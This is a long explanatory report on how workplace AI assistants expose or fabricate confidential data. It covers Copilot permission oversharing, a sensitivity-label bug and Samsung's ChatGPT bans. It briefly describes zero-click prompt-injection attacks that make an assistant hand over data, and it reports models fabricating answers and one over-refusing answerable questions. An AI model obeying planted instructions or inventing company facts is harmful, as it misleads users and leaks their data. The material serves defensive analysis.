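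Unlike a public search engine's index, a company's internal index stays inside the company's own account, and its results depend on who is asking. A rival buyer can't search it for the manager's template, but her colleagues can, unless somebody at the firm has correctly set a permission or rule that keeps the document out of their answers.

### A salary file that was open to everyone

Suppose that in 2021 an HR officer at the manager's firm set up a SharePoint site for the annual pay review. Only three department heads needed to see it, but he gave access to "Everyone except external users", a built-in group that covers the entire staff. He then saved a Word document there called "Review outcomes", which listed each employee's name, grade and base pay.

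For five years anybody at the firm could have opened the file, but only HR and the three department heads knew the site existed. An employee who searched for "salary" would have missed the file, because it uses "base pay" throughout.

In 2026 the firm buys Copilot, which indexes the document along with everything else. The manager asks Copilot what raise she should request at her next review. Her question is close in meaning to the document, and the permission check confirms that she may open it. Copilot passes the lines about buyers to the model, which suggests $94,000 because another senior buyer, whom it names, earns that much. The link below the answer opens the full list of salaries, though she was not looking for anybody's salary.

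If the HR officer had given access to only the three department heads, the permission check would have kept the document out of her results. A link might also have been safer. According to Microsoft, a document shared through a link that works for everyone in a company is added only to the individual indexes of people who click the link, not to the company-wide index.

### The assistant or the permission

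Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* blames mistakes like the HR officer's. Its examples include sharing files with the everyone group and opening folders to more people than the restricted library that contains them. Even if the firm removed Copilot, any employee who came across the salary file could open it until the permission was corrected. Willison (2024) describes such incidents as AI systems "working exactly as advertised". He adds that companies had similar concerns more than twenty years ago, when they tried Google's search appliance on their internal files.

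Others argue that the difficulty of finding a file used to protect it. Redmond says security before Copilot relied more on obscurity than on planning. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells software for monitoring AI agents, makes the same point in John (2026), *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. He argues that firms built their permission systems assuming enough friction would deter curious people, but software doesn't get tired or frustrated. Microsoft concedes part of this in *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness*, which says Copilot does not raise anyone's access but makes existing access "far more visible and efficient".

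The manager would not have seen the salaries without both the open permission and the assistant. The permission is the better one to fix, since a determined snoop could have found the file without Copilot. But the mistake had done no known harm for five years, and a firm that installs an assistant without checking who can open what removes a protection it was relying on, knowingly or not. Microsoft is also partly responsible, because it creates the index automatically and customers cannot turn it off.

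Customers can exclude individual sites, and Microsoft suggests considering this for payroll, HR and financial data if a firm has no data loss prevention software. But Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that Copilot's answers may become inaccurate or incomplete when it has fewer documents to draw on. Most firms therefore also need to review their permissions.

### Reported cases

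In November 2024 Business Insider reported that some customers had installed Copilot and then found that staff could read HR documents or an executive's inbox. "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails," a Microsoft employee said. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024) quotes the explanation that IT departments had chosen "allow all" for some internal systems instead of selecting users one by one.

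Windows Central's *Is Microsoft flying a sinking ship with Copilot and 'gimmicky' AI tools?* quotes a Microsoft employee who gave "salary info" as an example of what Copilot shared without the customer intending it. The customers' own settings had allowed the access, although the article says Copilot can bypass security measures. Microsoft responded with new tools and a guide for customers, and now describes oversharing as one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot.

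John's article of 3 December 2026 starts from a comic video in which Copilot tells a fictional employee, Brenda, that her job ends in February, citing a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". But Bargury told John that his company had seen "many cases" in which AI agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had it.

None of these accounts names an affected company, and Bargury sells a remedy for the problem. The accounts suggest that such exposures probably happen, but they don't show how often. Firms have little reason to announce them, and an employee who finds the salary list may prefer to keep quiet.

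Figures from vendors don't measure how often workplace assistants show staff the wrong files. Concentric AI, a data security company, found that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 account was overshared, according to Petri. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* reports the company's finding that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. That count measures use rather than exposure, since it could include a finance director asking Copilot about her own budget.

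Firms' worry is better documented. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by CoreView, another vendor, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. Some of those that delayed may since have gone ahead.

### The confidential e-mails of early 2026

In the salary example, Copilot follows the firm's rules, but the rules are wrong. In January 2026, customers found that Copilot could also fail to follow correct rules. Microsoft lets a firm label e-mails and documents as confidential and write a data loss prevention rule that keeps labelled items out of Copilot. The rule failed for the Sent Items and Drafts mail folders, so Copilot Chat could summarise labelled messages stored there.

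According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory of 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. It is unclear how long the fault had existed before the first report.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft's full statement, which says the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The affected messages were ones the user had written. Suppose a manager had sent the finance director a confidential e-mail about dropping a supplier. Copilot could have included it in a summary for her, but the fault did not let the director or anyone else search her Sent Items. The director's copy was in his inbox, where the rule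 blocking Copilot from using confidential e-mails still worked.

TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably contained whole threads, including other people's e-mails. Copilot may therefore have processed text that the user did not write but would normally have received already. Microsoft's list of what its index covers also supports the company's account, because the index excludes shared mailboxes and those that a human assistant manages for someone else. According to the newsletter NextWave AI, officials at Britain's National Health Service similarly said that no patient data was exposed and that the e-mails Copilot had processed were visible only to their authors.

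TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* accepts Microsoft's defence that the user was cleared to read the e-mail, but calls it beside the point because the firm had forbidden the AI to process the message. A firm may reasonably set such a rule because it has promised a client to keep the client's papers away from AI tools, or because an employee might paste a summary into a document for a wider audience without noticing that it draws on a confidential message. The evidence points to a failure in the control over processing. There is no sign that colleagues read one another's mail, although several headlines used the word "exposed", which suggests something worse.

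Even when the rule works, Copilot can reveal that protected material exists. After the fix, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the rule with a labelled message about an imaginary "Project Bunny". Copilot refused to disclose the contents but said it had found an internal reference to the project.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Outsiders can also try to exploit retrieval. The model receives the user's question and the retrieved text in the same context window, and it may treat a sentence in an e-mail or document as an instruction. An attacker can therefore plant text meant to make the assistant hand over data that the user is allowed to see. In June 2025, researchers reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning one that needs no action by the victim. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić,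 2026), published on 5 December 2026, covers three similar methods, together named ReLeak. Correct permissions limit what such an attack can reach but don't prevent it, because the assistant acts with the victim's own access. Since August, administrators have been able to keep external or untrusted e-mails out of Copilot's source material, but the setting is off by default, according to *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026).

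### How retrieval changes fabrication

Retrieval lets the reader open the file an answer is based on. If an assistant tells the manager that section 4.2 of the Supplier Policy requires legal approval, and links to a file, she can read section 4.2. An invented policy has no file, so the link will be missing or broken, or will lead to some other document.

A working link shows only that the document exists. The model may still have misread it or combined it with something else. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a month-long trial of a workplace assistant that cited its sources. The assistant's developers saw claims that did not match the cited text and citations that were hard to verify.

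The software may also retrieve the wrong document, because company files include old drafts, duplicates and policies that contradict one another. An assistant that accurately quotes a 2019 policy can still mislead staff if the policy has since changed. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built a test collection of about 500,000 invented company documents and added misfiled, near-duplicate and conflicting ones, because public collections don't reflect how firms store information.

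Microsoft warns that Copilot "may give a more general answer" when it finds nothing. The answer can then seem to contain a company rule that doesn't exist, because a statement about what companies usually require can read like a statement about this one. Answers can also vary with file permissions. The head of legal may get the firm's real approval rule, with a link, while a manager who can't open that file asks the same question and gets a plausible generality.

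### Accuracy with the documents supplied

*Orbit AI* (2026) compares models on 100 questions about company information in three conditions: without documents, with retrieved documents, and as an agent that can also use software tools. Twenty had no answer in the files, so the correct response was to say so. The table reports these questions separately from the other 80 because the overall scores obscure a large difference between the two groups.

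| Model and condition | 80 answerable questions | 20 unanswerable questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 FL, no documents | 3% | 100% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 FL, documents | 41% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.5 FL, tools | 68% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.2, no documents | 4% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.2, documents | 38% | 75% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2, tools | 41% | 70% | 47% |

Without documents, Gemini earned almost all its points by declining to answer. Documents helped both models with answerable questions. They also made Llama, an older open model, much less likely to answer when it should have declined, although it still failed on at least a quarter of those questions. The test is small, and the two models' answers were graded under different versions of the marking rules, so the difference between the models is less reliable than each model's improvement with documents.

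Stronger models can also fail to detect that an answer is missing. On *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), which uses workplace records that include images, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall accuracy, 68.0% when given 50 retrieved records. On unanswerable questions it scored 65.5%, compared with 87.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 74% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. A firm that chose its assistant by overall accuracy would have picked one of the models more likely to invent an answer when the records contained none.

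*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) comes closest to the case of the manager's Supplier Policy, because it tests models with questions about people and things that do not exist in the supplied documents. With about 128,000 tokens in the context window, DeepSeek-V3 found and read the right document for 88.3% of ordinary questions, but it made up answers to 30.4% of questions about nonexistent things. Most models fabricated more as the text got longer. GLM-4.5 fabricated nothing at 32,000 tokens, so fabrication is not inevitable.

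Error rates are much lower when the model receives exactly the right passage. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested this on 2,989 answers for each combination of model and instructions. Gemma 4, a model small enough to run on a phone, contradicted or went beyond the passage in 2.6% to 3.6% of answers, and a far larger Qwen model did so in 1.0% to 3.7%. Other AI models graded the answers, and the result depends heavily on the method, since a second estimate put the Qwen model's rate at 96%, which the paper attributes to its long answers.

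Telling an assistant not to make things up does reduce fabrication. But *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5-mini, when given such an instruction, also refused questions whose answers were in the text. A model that refuses everything would score 100% for faithfulness, so firms need to test an assistant with questions its documents can answer as well as questions about documents that do not exist.

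## Telling a fabricated document from a leaked one

A sales manager at one of the firm's suppliers asks a chatbot about the firm's buying plans and e-mails a screenshot of the answer to the firm's purchasing manager. The answer describes an internal memo called "Valve Supplier Consolidation", with a plan to cut the firm's valve suppliers from five to two by March. The purchasing manager has never seen a memo with that title, but the firm does have a confidential plan to cut its valve suppliers from five to three by June.

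She may suspect a leak, or remember that chatbots make things up. The screenshot is consistent with both, and with several other explanations.

| Explanation | How the text reached the screen | Has the plan got out? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The model predicted a likely memo | No |
| Coincidence | The model guessed, and part of the guess was right | No, unless somebody confirms it |
| Public source | The chatbot found or had learned from a public page about the plan | Yes, but somewhere else first |
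| Memorisation | The provider trained the model on text that contained the plan | Yes |
| Retrieval | The software fetched a file that the user's account can reach | Only if he should not have had access |
| Software fault | The provider's system showed him another customer's text | Yes |
| Compromised account | A stranger used his account and left the text there | Yes |

These explanations can overlap. For example, if a software fault loses a user's file, the model may invent the contents.

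### Sources, tools and repetition

Before testing anything, the sales manager should save the whole conversation, including his prompts, any uploaded files, the date, the model's name and the settings for search and memory. Deleting the chat to protect the secret would destroy the best record of how it appeared. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) also puts preserving evidence ahead of containing the damage.

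He can then check whether the chatbot searched the web, opened a file or used a connected application. If one of its listed sources describes the plan, that source is the likely origin of the text, and the firm can ask how the plan got there. If the source is only a trade article about manufacturers using fewer suppliers, the model probably made up the rest. A missing source proves little, since invented and memorised text both appear without one. He can also reread his own prompts. If he wrote that he had heard the firm was dropping some of its five valve suppliers, the most convincing detail came from him.

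The next check is to ask the same question in new conversations, with memory, search and connected applications turned off. The prompt should leave out details of the real plan, because including them would disclose them to the provider and the model could repeat them. If the memo's title, numbers and date change every time, the model is probably guessing, although models reproduce some memorised text only occasionally.

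A memo that stays the same when the prompt is repeated is harder to interpret, because models can repeat their inventions. The best evidence comes from programming, where models sometimes recommend packages (ready-made software components) that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, studied these invented names. According to a summary by the security company Socket, when the researchers ran the same prompt ten more times, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did.

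In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with factual questions. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, drew 15 more answers to each, and called the error "self-consistent" if all the answers meant the same thing. They tested methods for detecting errors, including one that measures how much repeated answers vary. Guessing would score 0.5. With a Llama model on science questions, this method scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Larger models made fewer errors that varied than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

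Repetition is more informative when the text is long. If a model has a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each step, it will repeat a three-token name 97% of the time, but a 1,000-token document only about once in 23,000 attempts. A long text that stays the same word for word is therefore unlikely to be a fresh invention each time, unless somebody has turned off the randomness in the model's choices, in which case even invented text can repeat exactly.

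The sales manager could also try a chatbot from another company. Tan and colleagues found that when one model consistently made the same error on a question, a second model consistently made that error too only 9.6% of the time. But *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five recent models from four providers and found 104 package names that all five had invented.

If chatbots from two companies describe the same suspected leaked memo, the match is more likely to come from a public source or an obvious guess than from a leak by one provider. If only OpenAI had trained on a chat about the memo, that would not explain why Claude could describe it too. If only one company's chatbot describes the memo, it could be either invented or leaked.

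### Comparing the text with the real record

The purchasing manager has something the sales manager lacks, the real plan, so she can compare the two. She should count only details that would be hard to guess. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give a rough upper limit on the chance that a model produces a given text without having trained on it:

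chance of a false match ≲ prompts tried ÷ plausible answers

The formula assumes all the plausible answers are about equally likely. A firm with five suppliers can cut them to four, three, two or one, in any of twelve months, which makes 48 possible plans. After twenty attempts the limit is 20/48, or about 42%, so even the correct number and month would be weak evidence of a leak. But a 50-token paragraph with only two plausible choices at each token would have about 10¹⁵ possible versions, and the limit after twenty attempts would be about one in 56 trillion.

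A long word-for-word match with a real document practically rules out invention and coincidence, but the chatbot could have copied the passage from the prompt, a public page, a retrieved file or another customer's text.

General familiarity with a document is much weaker evidence of a leak than a word-for-word match. Zhang, Das and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence. A model could produce such summaries from the books' Wikipedia pages. It could also describe a firm's strategy from press interviews and job advertisements, without access to the strategy paper.

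A firm can make the comparison easier by putting a random code in each confidential document in advance. The same paper suggests a nine-digit identifier for news articles. A model that was never given the code has a one in a billion chance of producing it in a single attempt. If the model's probabilities are available, an investigator can instead rank the true code against all possible codes by probability, as in OpenAI's experiments with planted codes. If the model has never trained on the code, the chance that the code ranks in the top 1% is at most 1%. The method works only if nobody has repeated the code elsewhere.

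The record that investigators check against can also be wrong. In earlier versions of his study, Churilov counted 26 names as inventions shared by all five models, although the models had used them correctly. Programmers call some packages by one name in their code and download them under another, and he had checked only the download names. The purchasing manager could make a similar mistake if the plan has a working title that she doesn't know.

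Dates also help distinguish a fabricated document from a leaked one. Somebody registered about 1% of the invented package names in Churilov's study within six months, so he compares each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. If the firm writes a memo called "Valve Supplier Consolidation" a week after the screenshot, that memo cannot be the source of the chatbot's answer.

### Access logs and the provider

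The firm's logs can show who opened the plan and sometimes whether anyone uploaded it to a chatbot. They may also show that the sales manager has guest access to a shared folder containing the plan, in which case a chatbot connected to his files could have retrieved it. But a logged upload does not prove that the chatbot's answer to the sales manager came from it, and even if the logs show no upload, an employee could have uploaded the plan from a personal phone.

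A model cannot have memorised a plan that the firm wrote after the model's training ended. But the published cut-off date is not a safe guide, because OpenAI and other developers acknowledge using some later data, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues.

Only the provider can check whether a fault mixed up two customers' data, who logged in to the account, and which chats went into training. It also has an interest in denying responsibility, and outsiders can seldom verify its answer. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a developer can create a false training log that omits a disputed item and still leads to the finished model. This is not evidence that any provider has done so, but a training log alone cannot prove that an item was left out of training. A provider's admission is stronger evidence than its denial, because the provider has little to gain from a false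 admission.

### Asking the chatbot

Asking the chatbot where it got the memo is the easiest check but one of the weakest. A chatbot may name a source and then retract the claim when pressed, as with the Wealthfront deck. A model has no access to a list of its training documents or to the provider's servers, so neither answer shows whether the memo was leaked or fabricated.

A chatbot's answers about its sources are not entirely arbitrary. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, such as what the capital of France is. Once a model had answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. A model that had answered "Paris" typically named the document if the fact was in it, and its own knowledge if the document was about something else.

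The researchers then looked for what determined these reports. As a model reads and writes, the software stores intermediate calculations for each token, which the model uses to process later tokens. Replacing the document's stored calculations once the model had answered had no effect on the report. But when the researchers replaced the stored calculations for the question and answer with those from a run with a different kind of document, every report changed to match that run, even though the words of the question and answer were the same.

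A model's report can therefore reflect how it processed the question, but that does not make such reports reliable. The researchers used only runs in which the original report was the expected one, and they state that they did not establish general accuracy. The choice they offered also would not distinguish a leaked document from a fabricated one, because memorised and invented text would both count as the model's own "knowledge".

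Conversation can further distort these reports. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found that they identified the source of material almost perfectly in single trials, but that the pattern changed when the test was delayed. Corrective feedback made the models' confidence diverge from their accuracy. A user who keeps questioning a chatbot about a suspicious memo may therefore change how certain it sounds without getting a more accurate answer.

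### Claude's training document

In late 2025, a long text that looked invented turned out to be real. Richard Weiss was trying to get Claude Opus 4.5 to reveal its system message, the instructions Anthropic adds before a user types anything. The answer sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss was used to Claude models inventing such sections and suspected this one was invented too. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes his account of regenerating the response ten times and finding only one difference, a missing parenthesis.

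Weiss later recovered about 14,000 tokens of text on Claude's character and values. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* explains that he ran several copies of Claude and combined their output. This removes errors that occur in only one copy, but not errors that all of them make. Regenerating a response keeps the earlier conversation, so it is a weaker test than asking again in a new chat.

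The repetition, especially of such a long text, gave Weiss good reason to investigate, but it could not show that Anthropic had written it. Willison had seen the document but waited to report it until somebody confirmed it. Amanda Askell of Anthropic did, writing that it was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it". She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, though most were "pretty faithful", so readers still could not rely on every sentence.

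Anthropic published the full document in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) gives its length as more than 35,000 tokens. The difference in length does not show how much Weiss missed, because Anthropic was still revising the text when he extracted his version.

In one confirmed case, a chatbot reproduced an internal company document from its weights. But the document belonged to the chatbot's developer, which had deliberately trained the model on it. The case therefore differs from one in which a customer's contract appears in the training data only once.

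### Amazon's warning of 2023

In January 2023 Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* reported that an Amazon lawyer had told staff on the company's internal chat system not to give ChatGPT confidential information, including code, because OpenAI might use it to train "a further iteration". She added that she had "already seen instances" where ChatGPT's output "closely matches existing material".

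The timing makes it doubtful that ChatGPT had learned Amazon's secrets from its employees, though people often read the match as evidence that it had. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, and the discussion on Amazon's chat system began the following month. For an employee's prompt to cause the match, OpenAI would have had to collect it, train on it and release the new version within weeks. The lawyer also described training on employees' prompts as a future risk.

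There were also simpler explanations for the resemblance. Amazon's cloud business publishes a lot of technical documentation, and an answer based on it could easily resemble an internal one. An internal team had found that ChatGPT answered the unit's customer-support questions very well. Another employee reported that ChatGPT had solved several of Amazon's interview questions, but he had given it the questions, and a correct solution to a programming problem often looks like the one on file.

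The lawyer did not give an example in the quoted message, and "existing material" does not necessarily mean confidential material. A leak from another source remains possible. To test this, Amazon would have needed to compare the saved output with the internal text and look for public copies. Amazon did not comment to Business Insider, and OpenAI referred the publication to an FAQ page.

### Amazon Q

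Later that year Amazon launched Q, its own chatbot for businesses. Three days after the announcement, Platformer's *Amazon’s Q has ‘severe hallucinations’ and leaks confidential data in public preview* reported on leaked internal documents in which employees made both claims. The data Q allegedly leaked included the locations of Amazon's data centres, internal discount programmes and unreleased features. One employee had rated the problem serious enough to page engineers at night.

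Q could have both invented and leaked information, but any one detail was unlikely to be both. If it gave a false address for a data centre, it had not leaked the real one. Each answer therefore had to be checked separately against Amazon's records.

Even a correct address would not have proved that Q had leaked confidential data. The trade publication DCD points out that in 2018 WikiLeaks published internal Amazon documents showing where the company's data centres were in 2015, and that reporting on planning documents had since revealed others. An address in those sources could have reached Q through public text. A correct address for a newer site that appeared in none of them would have been more worrying.

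Amazon first said that it had identified no security issue as a result of the employees' feedback. After publication, it told Platformer that Q "has not leaked confidential information." Amazon has the most to lose, but it is also the only company able to compare Q's answers with the real records. The employees' description shows that they were alarmed, but outsiders cannot tell whether the alarming details were true without seeing the answers.

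### Files that users did not recognise

Several people have asked a chatbot about their own file and received what looked like someone else's. The best-documented case began in May 2025, when a security researcher known as requilence (2025) sent long audio recordings to an OpenAI transcription model. The model returned unrelated material in several languages, including a detailed financial report on a company in Kazakhstan.

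The researcher asked ChatGPT for the same report with web search off, and it replied that it had no financial statements for the company. He took this as proof that the report came from another customer's session, and told OpenAI that its service was leaking. But a model that lacks the real figures can still invent some, so the reply didn't show that the report was real.

OpenAI answered on 16 July, seven weeks after the researcher's first message and one day after he went public. It said that recordings over a certain limit had reached the model as an empty request, and the model had generated text from a random starting point. The researcher then looked at the report again and saw that most of its figures were round numbers, such as 17,000,000, and that they didn't match public filings or media reports. He accepted the explanation and apologised. If he had checked the figures against those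 filings in May, he might not have made the accusation, though he would still have been right to report a fault.

Other cases were never resolved. *Be careful with the documents you upload to ChatGPT*, a post shared on a forum for software testers, describes a user who asked ChatGPT to return to an uploaded report. ChatGPT instead produced material that seemed to come from other documents, first names and personal stories from an unknown source, then details from a company's merger papers. It later told the user that the documents were not real. For the reasons already given, that statement is weak evidence. Searching for the company and the deal would have been a better test.

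A post on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGpt giving me information that does not exist in my PDF*, reports that ChatGPT described a file of exams first as a police report and then as court papers. Another user thought ChatGPT was more likely to have invented these contents than leaked them. The discussion also mentions that ChatGPT once called a PDF empty when it was not, which supports the idea that the software sometimes fails to read a file and the model makes up its contents.

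In *ChatGPT Generated Unrelated Student Information When Summarizing a PDF*, ChatGPT's answer contained a student's name, father's name, date of birth and enrolment number. The user gave the same file to Grok, which summarised it correctly. This suggests the file was readable, but it doesn't show whether the student exists. The university could check the enrolment number.

*Security Flaw in OpenAI GPT-4.1 Exposes Other User Files (or hallucination)* is harder to dismiss. It reports that new conversations returned different documents, and that some contained e-mail addresses or other details that turned out to be real. A model inventing documents would produce different ones each time. Real e-mail addresses point more towards a leak, but a model can learn them from public pages or guess them from a company's usual format.

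The author also noticed that, within a conversation, each answer seemed to contain the file from the previous request. If the software was running one file behind, the first request would have had no earlier file to return. The software might have fetched another customer's file, as the author feared, or left the model to invent one. OpenAI could check its records to see which happened.

An unfamiliar document may be the user's own. In *Wrong analysis/reading of PDF document*, a student found that answers about new lecture notes came from PDFs they had uploaded earlier in a different chat. Users should search their own files before suspecting that a document leaked from someone else.

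### Support tickets in a stranger's history

In January 2024 Chase Whiteside, a ChatGPT user in Brooklyn, returned from a short break to find unfamiliar conversations in his chat history. In one, someone troubleshooting a support system for a pharmacy's prescription portal had pasted in usernames and passwords. Others contained a research proposal and programming code. Ars Technica's *OpenAI says mysterious chat histories resulted from account takeover* (2024) originally reported that ChatGPT was leaking private conversations.

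ChatGPT probably did not invent the text, because it appeared in saved conversations that Whiteside had not started. The likelier explanations were that a fault had shown him other accounts' chats or that strangers had used his account. OpenAI found successful logins from Sri Lanka at about the time the conversations were created. It concluded that somebody had stolen his login details and added the account to a pool that gave people free access. It told Android Authority that this "was not a case of ChatGPT showing another users' history."

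Whiteside doubted OpenAI's explanation, since he had a fairly strong password that he used on only one other service. He could not check, because ChatGPT did not then let users see recent logins. OpenAI's explanation is more likely, because it rests on records that match in both time and place, but the company under suspicion held those records. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is leaking… again* repeats the original accusation without OpenAI's explanation, so a reader who finds only that article will be misled.

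If the passwords were real, OpenAI's finding still meant that the pharmacy worker had exposed them to Whiteside and perhaps to everyone else using the account. The pharmacy would have needed to change them whichever explanation was right.

Software faults can also expose chats. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes a more serious flaw that OpenAI fixed on 26 October 2026. An attacker could have stolen all the private conversations of anyone who opened a malicious shared chat while logged in. The researchers who found the flaw had tested it only on their own accounts.

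### When an invention is partly right

The sales manager's memo correctly states that there is a plan and how many suppliers there are now, but its target and date are wrong. He may have already known the number of suppliers, and many manufacturers try to use fewer. The match is therefore less striking than it seemed to the purchasing manager, who knew the secret when she read the memo.

Selective reporting also makes chance matches look like stronger evidence of a leak. If 10,000 people ask a chatbot about companies' plans and one invented answer in a thousand happens to match the real plans, ten people will have what looks like proof of a leak, and the other 9,990 will have no reason to mention their answers.

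A firm's reply to someone who sends a screenshot of a purported internal memo could do more damage than the screenshot. If the firm writes back that it is keeping three suppliers, not two, it confirms confidential information that the sender had only guessed at. Even "the date is wrong" tells the sender that there is a date. The firm would do better to say that it does not comment on purported internal documents, and to say the same about memos that are entirely false, because if it denies only the false ones, its silence about the others will reveal that they are real.

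When an invented memo is partly correct, the few people who knew about the plan will come under suspicion, and the firm may spend weeks looking for a leak that never happened. The firm can also dismiss a real leak because some details are wrong. The purchasing manager should therefore compare the screenshot with earlier drafts as well as the final plan. If the first draft proposed two suppliers by March, the errors that made the memo look invented are evidence that a copy of that draft leaked.

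## What firms do about it and how well it works

### Samsung, 2023 to 2026

Samsung Electronics has tried most of the available controls. It blocked ChatGPT, opened it to some staff, capped the length of prompts, banned it, built a replacement and finally bought business accounts.

On 11 March 2023, Samsung Electronics' semiconductor division lifted its block on ChatGPT so that staff could get to know the technology, but told them not to enter private information. The division that makes phones and appliances kept its block. *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023), published in Economist Korea, reported that three employees of the chip division had given ChatGPT company material within 20 days. One pasted the source code of a faulty program that downloads equipment measurements and asked for a fix. Another pasted code that identifies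 defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with an app from the Korean company Naver, and asked ChatGPT for minutes, so the contents of the meeting went to two outside companies.

All three pastes disclosed secrets to OpenAI, but no published evidence shows that the secrets reached anyone else. Jeong describes the code as entered into OpenAI's "learning data", and Dark Reading's *Samsung Engineers Feed Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Sparking Workplace AI Warnings* repeats the view that everything users share with ChatGPT ends up in training. OpenAI was allowed to train on such chats, but nobody outside the company knows whether it trained on these. Samsung was more careful in its notice to staff, warning that once text had reached an outside server, it was "impossible for the company to retrieve it".

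As an emergency measure, Samsung limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes. A Latin letter usually takes one byte and a Korean syllable three, so the limit allowed about 170 words of English or 340 syllables of Korean. This suited the problem Samsung had just had, careless bulk pasting, because an employee could no longer paste a whole program or meeting record in one go. But the purchasing manager's $41 price and the clause around it would fit easily, and since the limit applied to each prompt separately, she could enter a 20,000-character contract in twenty pieces. Samsung has published no figures on what staff pasted afterwards, and it did not answer questions from Dark Reading or CIO Dive at the time.

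On 1 May 2023 Samsung banned generative AI tools. In its memo, it threatened employees with "disciplinary action up to and including termination of employment" (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). Bloomberg reported that the ban covered company devices and networks. On personal devices, Samsung could only ask employees not to enter company information. In a revised memo, Samsung called the ban temporary. It also promised its own tools for translating and summarising documents, and that November it announced an in-house model, Gauss.

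The temporary ban lasted about three years. In April and May 2026, Samsung had 2,500 employees try ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. On 12 June it opened all three to the phone and appliance division. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, says Gauss remains in use because it is connected to Samsung's internal systems. On 21 June, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced business accounts for every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and for the phone and appliance division worldwide.

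Reports differ on when the chip division, where the trouble began, would get ChatGPT. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the division opened access on 12 June and was already using Claude. Nam, who wrote a day earlier and quotes the company, reports that the division had not yet settled a date. OpenAI's announcement does include the division's Korean staff in the agreement. Samsung was still writing detailed rules by job role in May and hasn't published them, so outsiders can't tell whether engineers may now paste the kind of code that caused the ban. 서 (2026) reported in *AI에게 일 맡기는 삼성…15개 계열사 보안 인력 확보전* that fifteen companies in the Samsung group were hiring security and governance staff that June, which suggests that the company expects some trouble.

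### Which other bans ended

Apple restricted ChatGPT in May 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported bans at JPMorgan and Bank of America. *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees* (Fortune, 2023) also lists Goldman Sachs, which was already developing its own tools. A Cisco survey cited by NBC Bay Area found that 27% of organisations had banned public generative AI tools at least temporarily.

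JPMorgan's chief data officer told CNBC that the bank's data set it apart and "we don't want it being used to train the model", as quoted in InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street’s AI productivity war*. About eighteen months after the restriction, the bank gave some 60,000 employees an assistant called LLM Suite, built on OpenAI's technology. It had not lifted its ban on consumer chatbots at that point, according to ITPro's *JP Morgan rolls out in-house chatbot to boost productivity*. American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* later reported that the rollout covered 250,000 employees and that the bank was vetting each new model before adding it.

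Apple, too, reportedly gave employees an internal chatbot, Enchanté, in November 2025. MacRumors' *Apple Employees Using 'Enchanté' Internal AI Chatbot to Speed Up Work* (2026) describes it as running approved models, including Claude and Gemini, locally or on private servers. Goldman gave its whole staff an in-house assistant in 2025. Although these firms have become more open to the technology, there is little sign that any of them has relaxed its objection to personal accounts.

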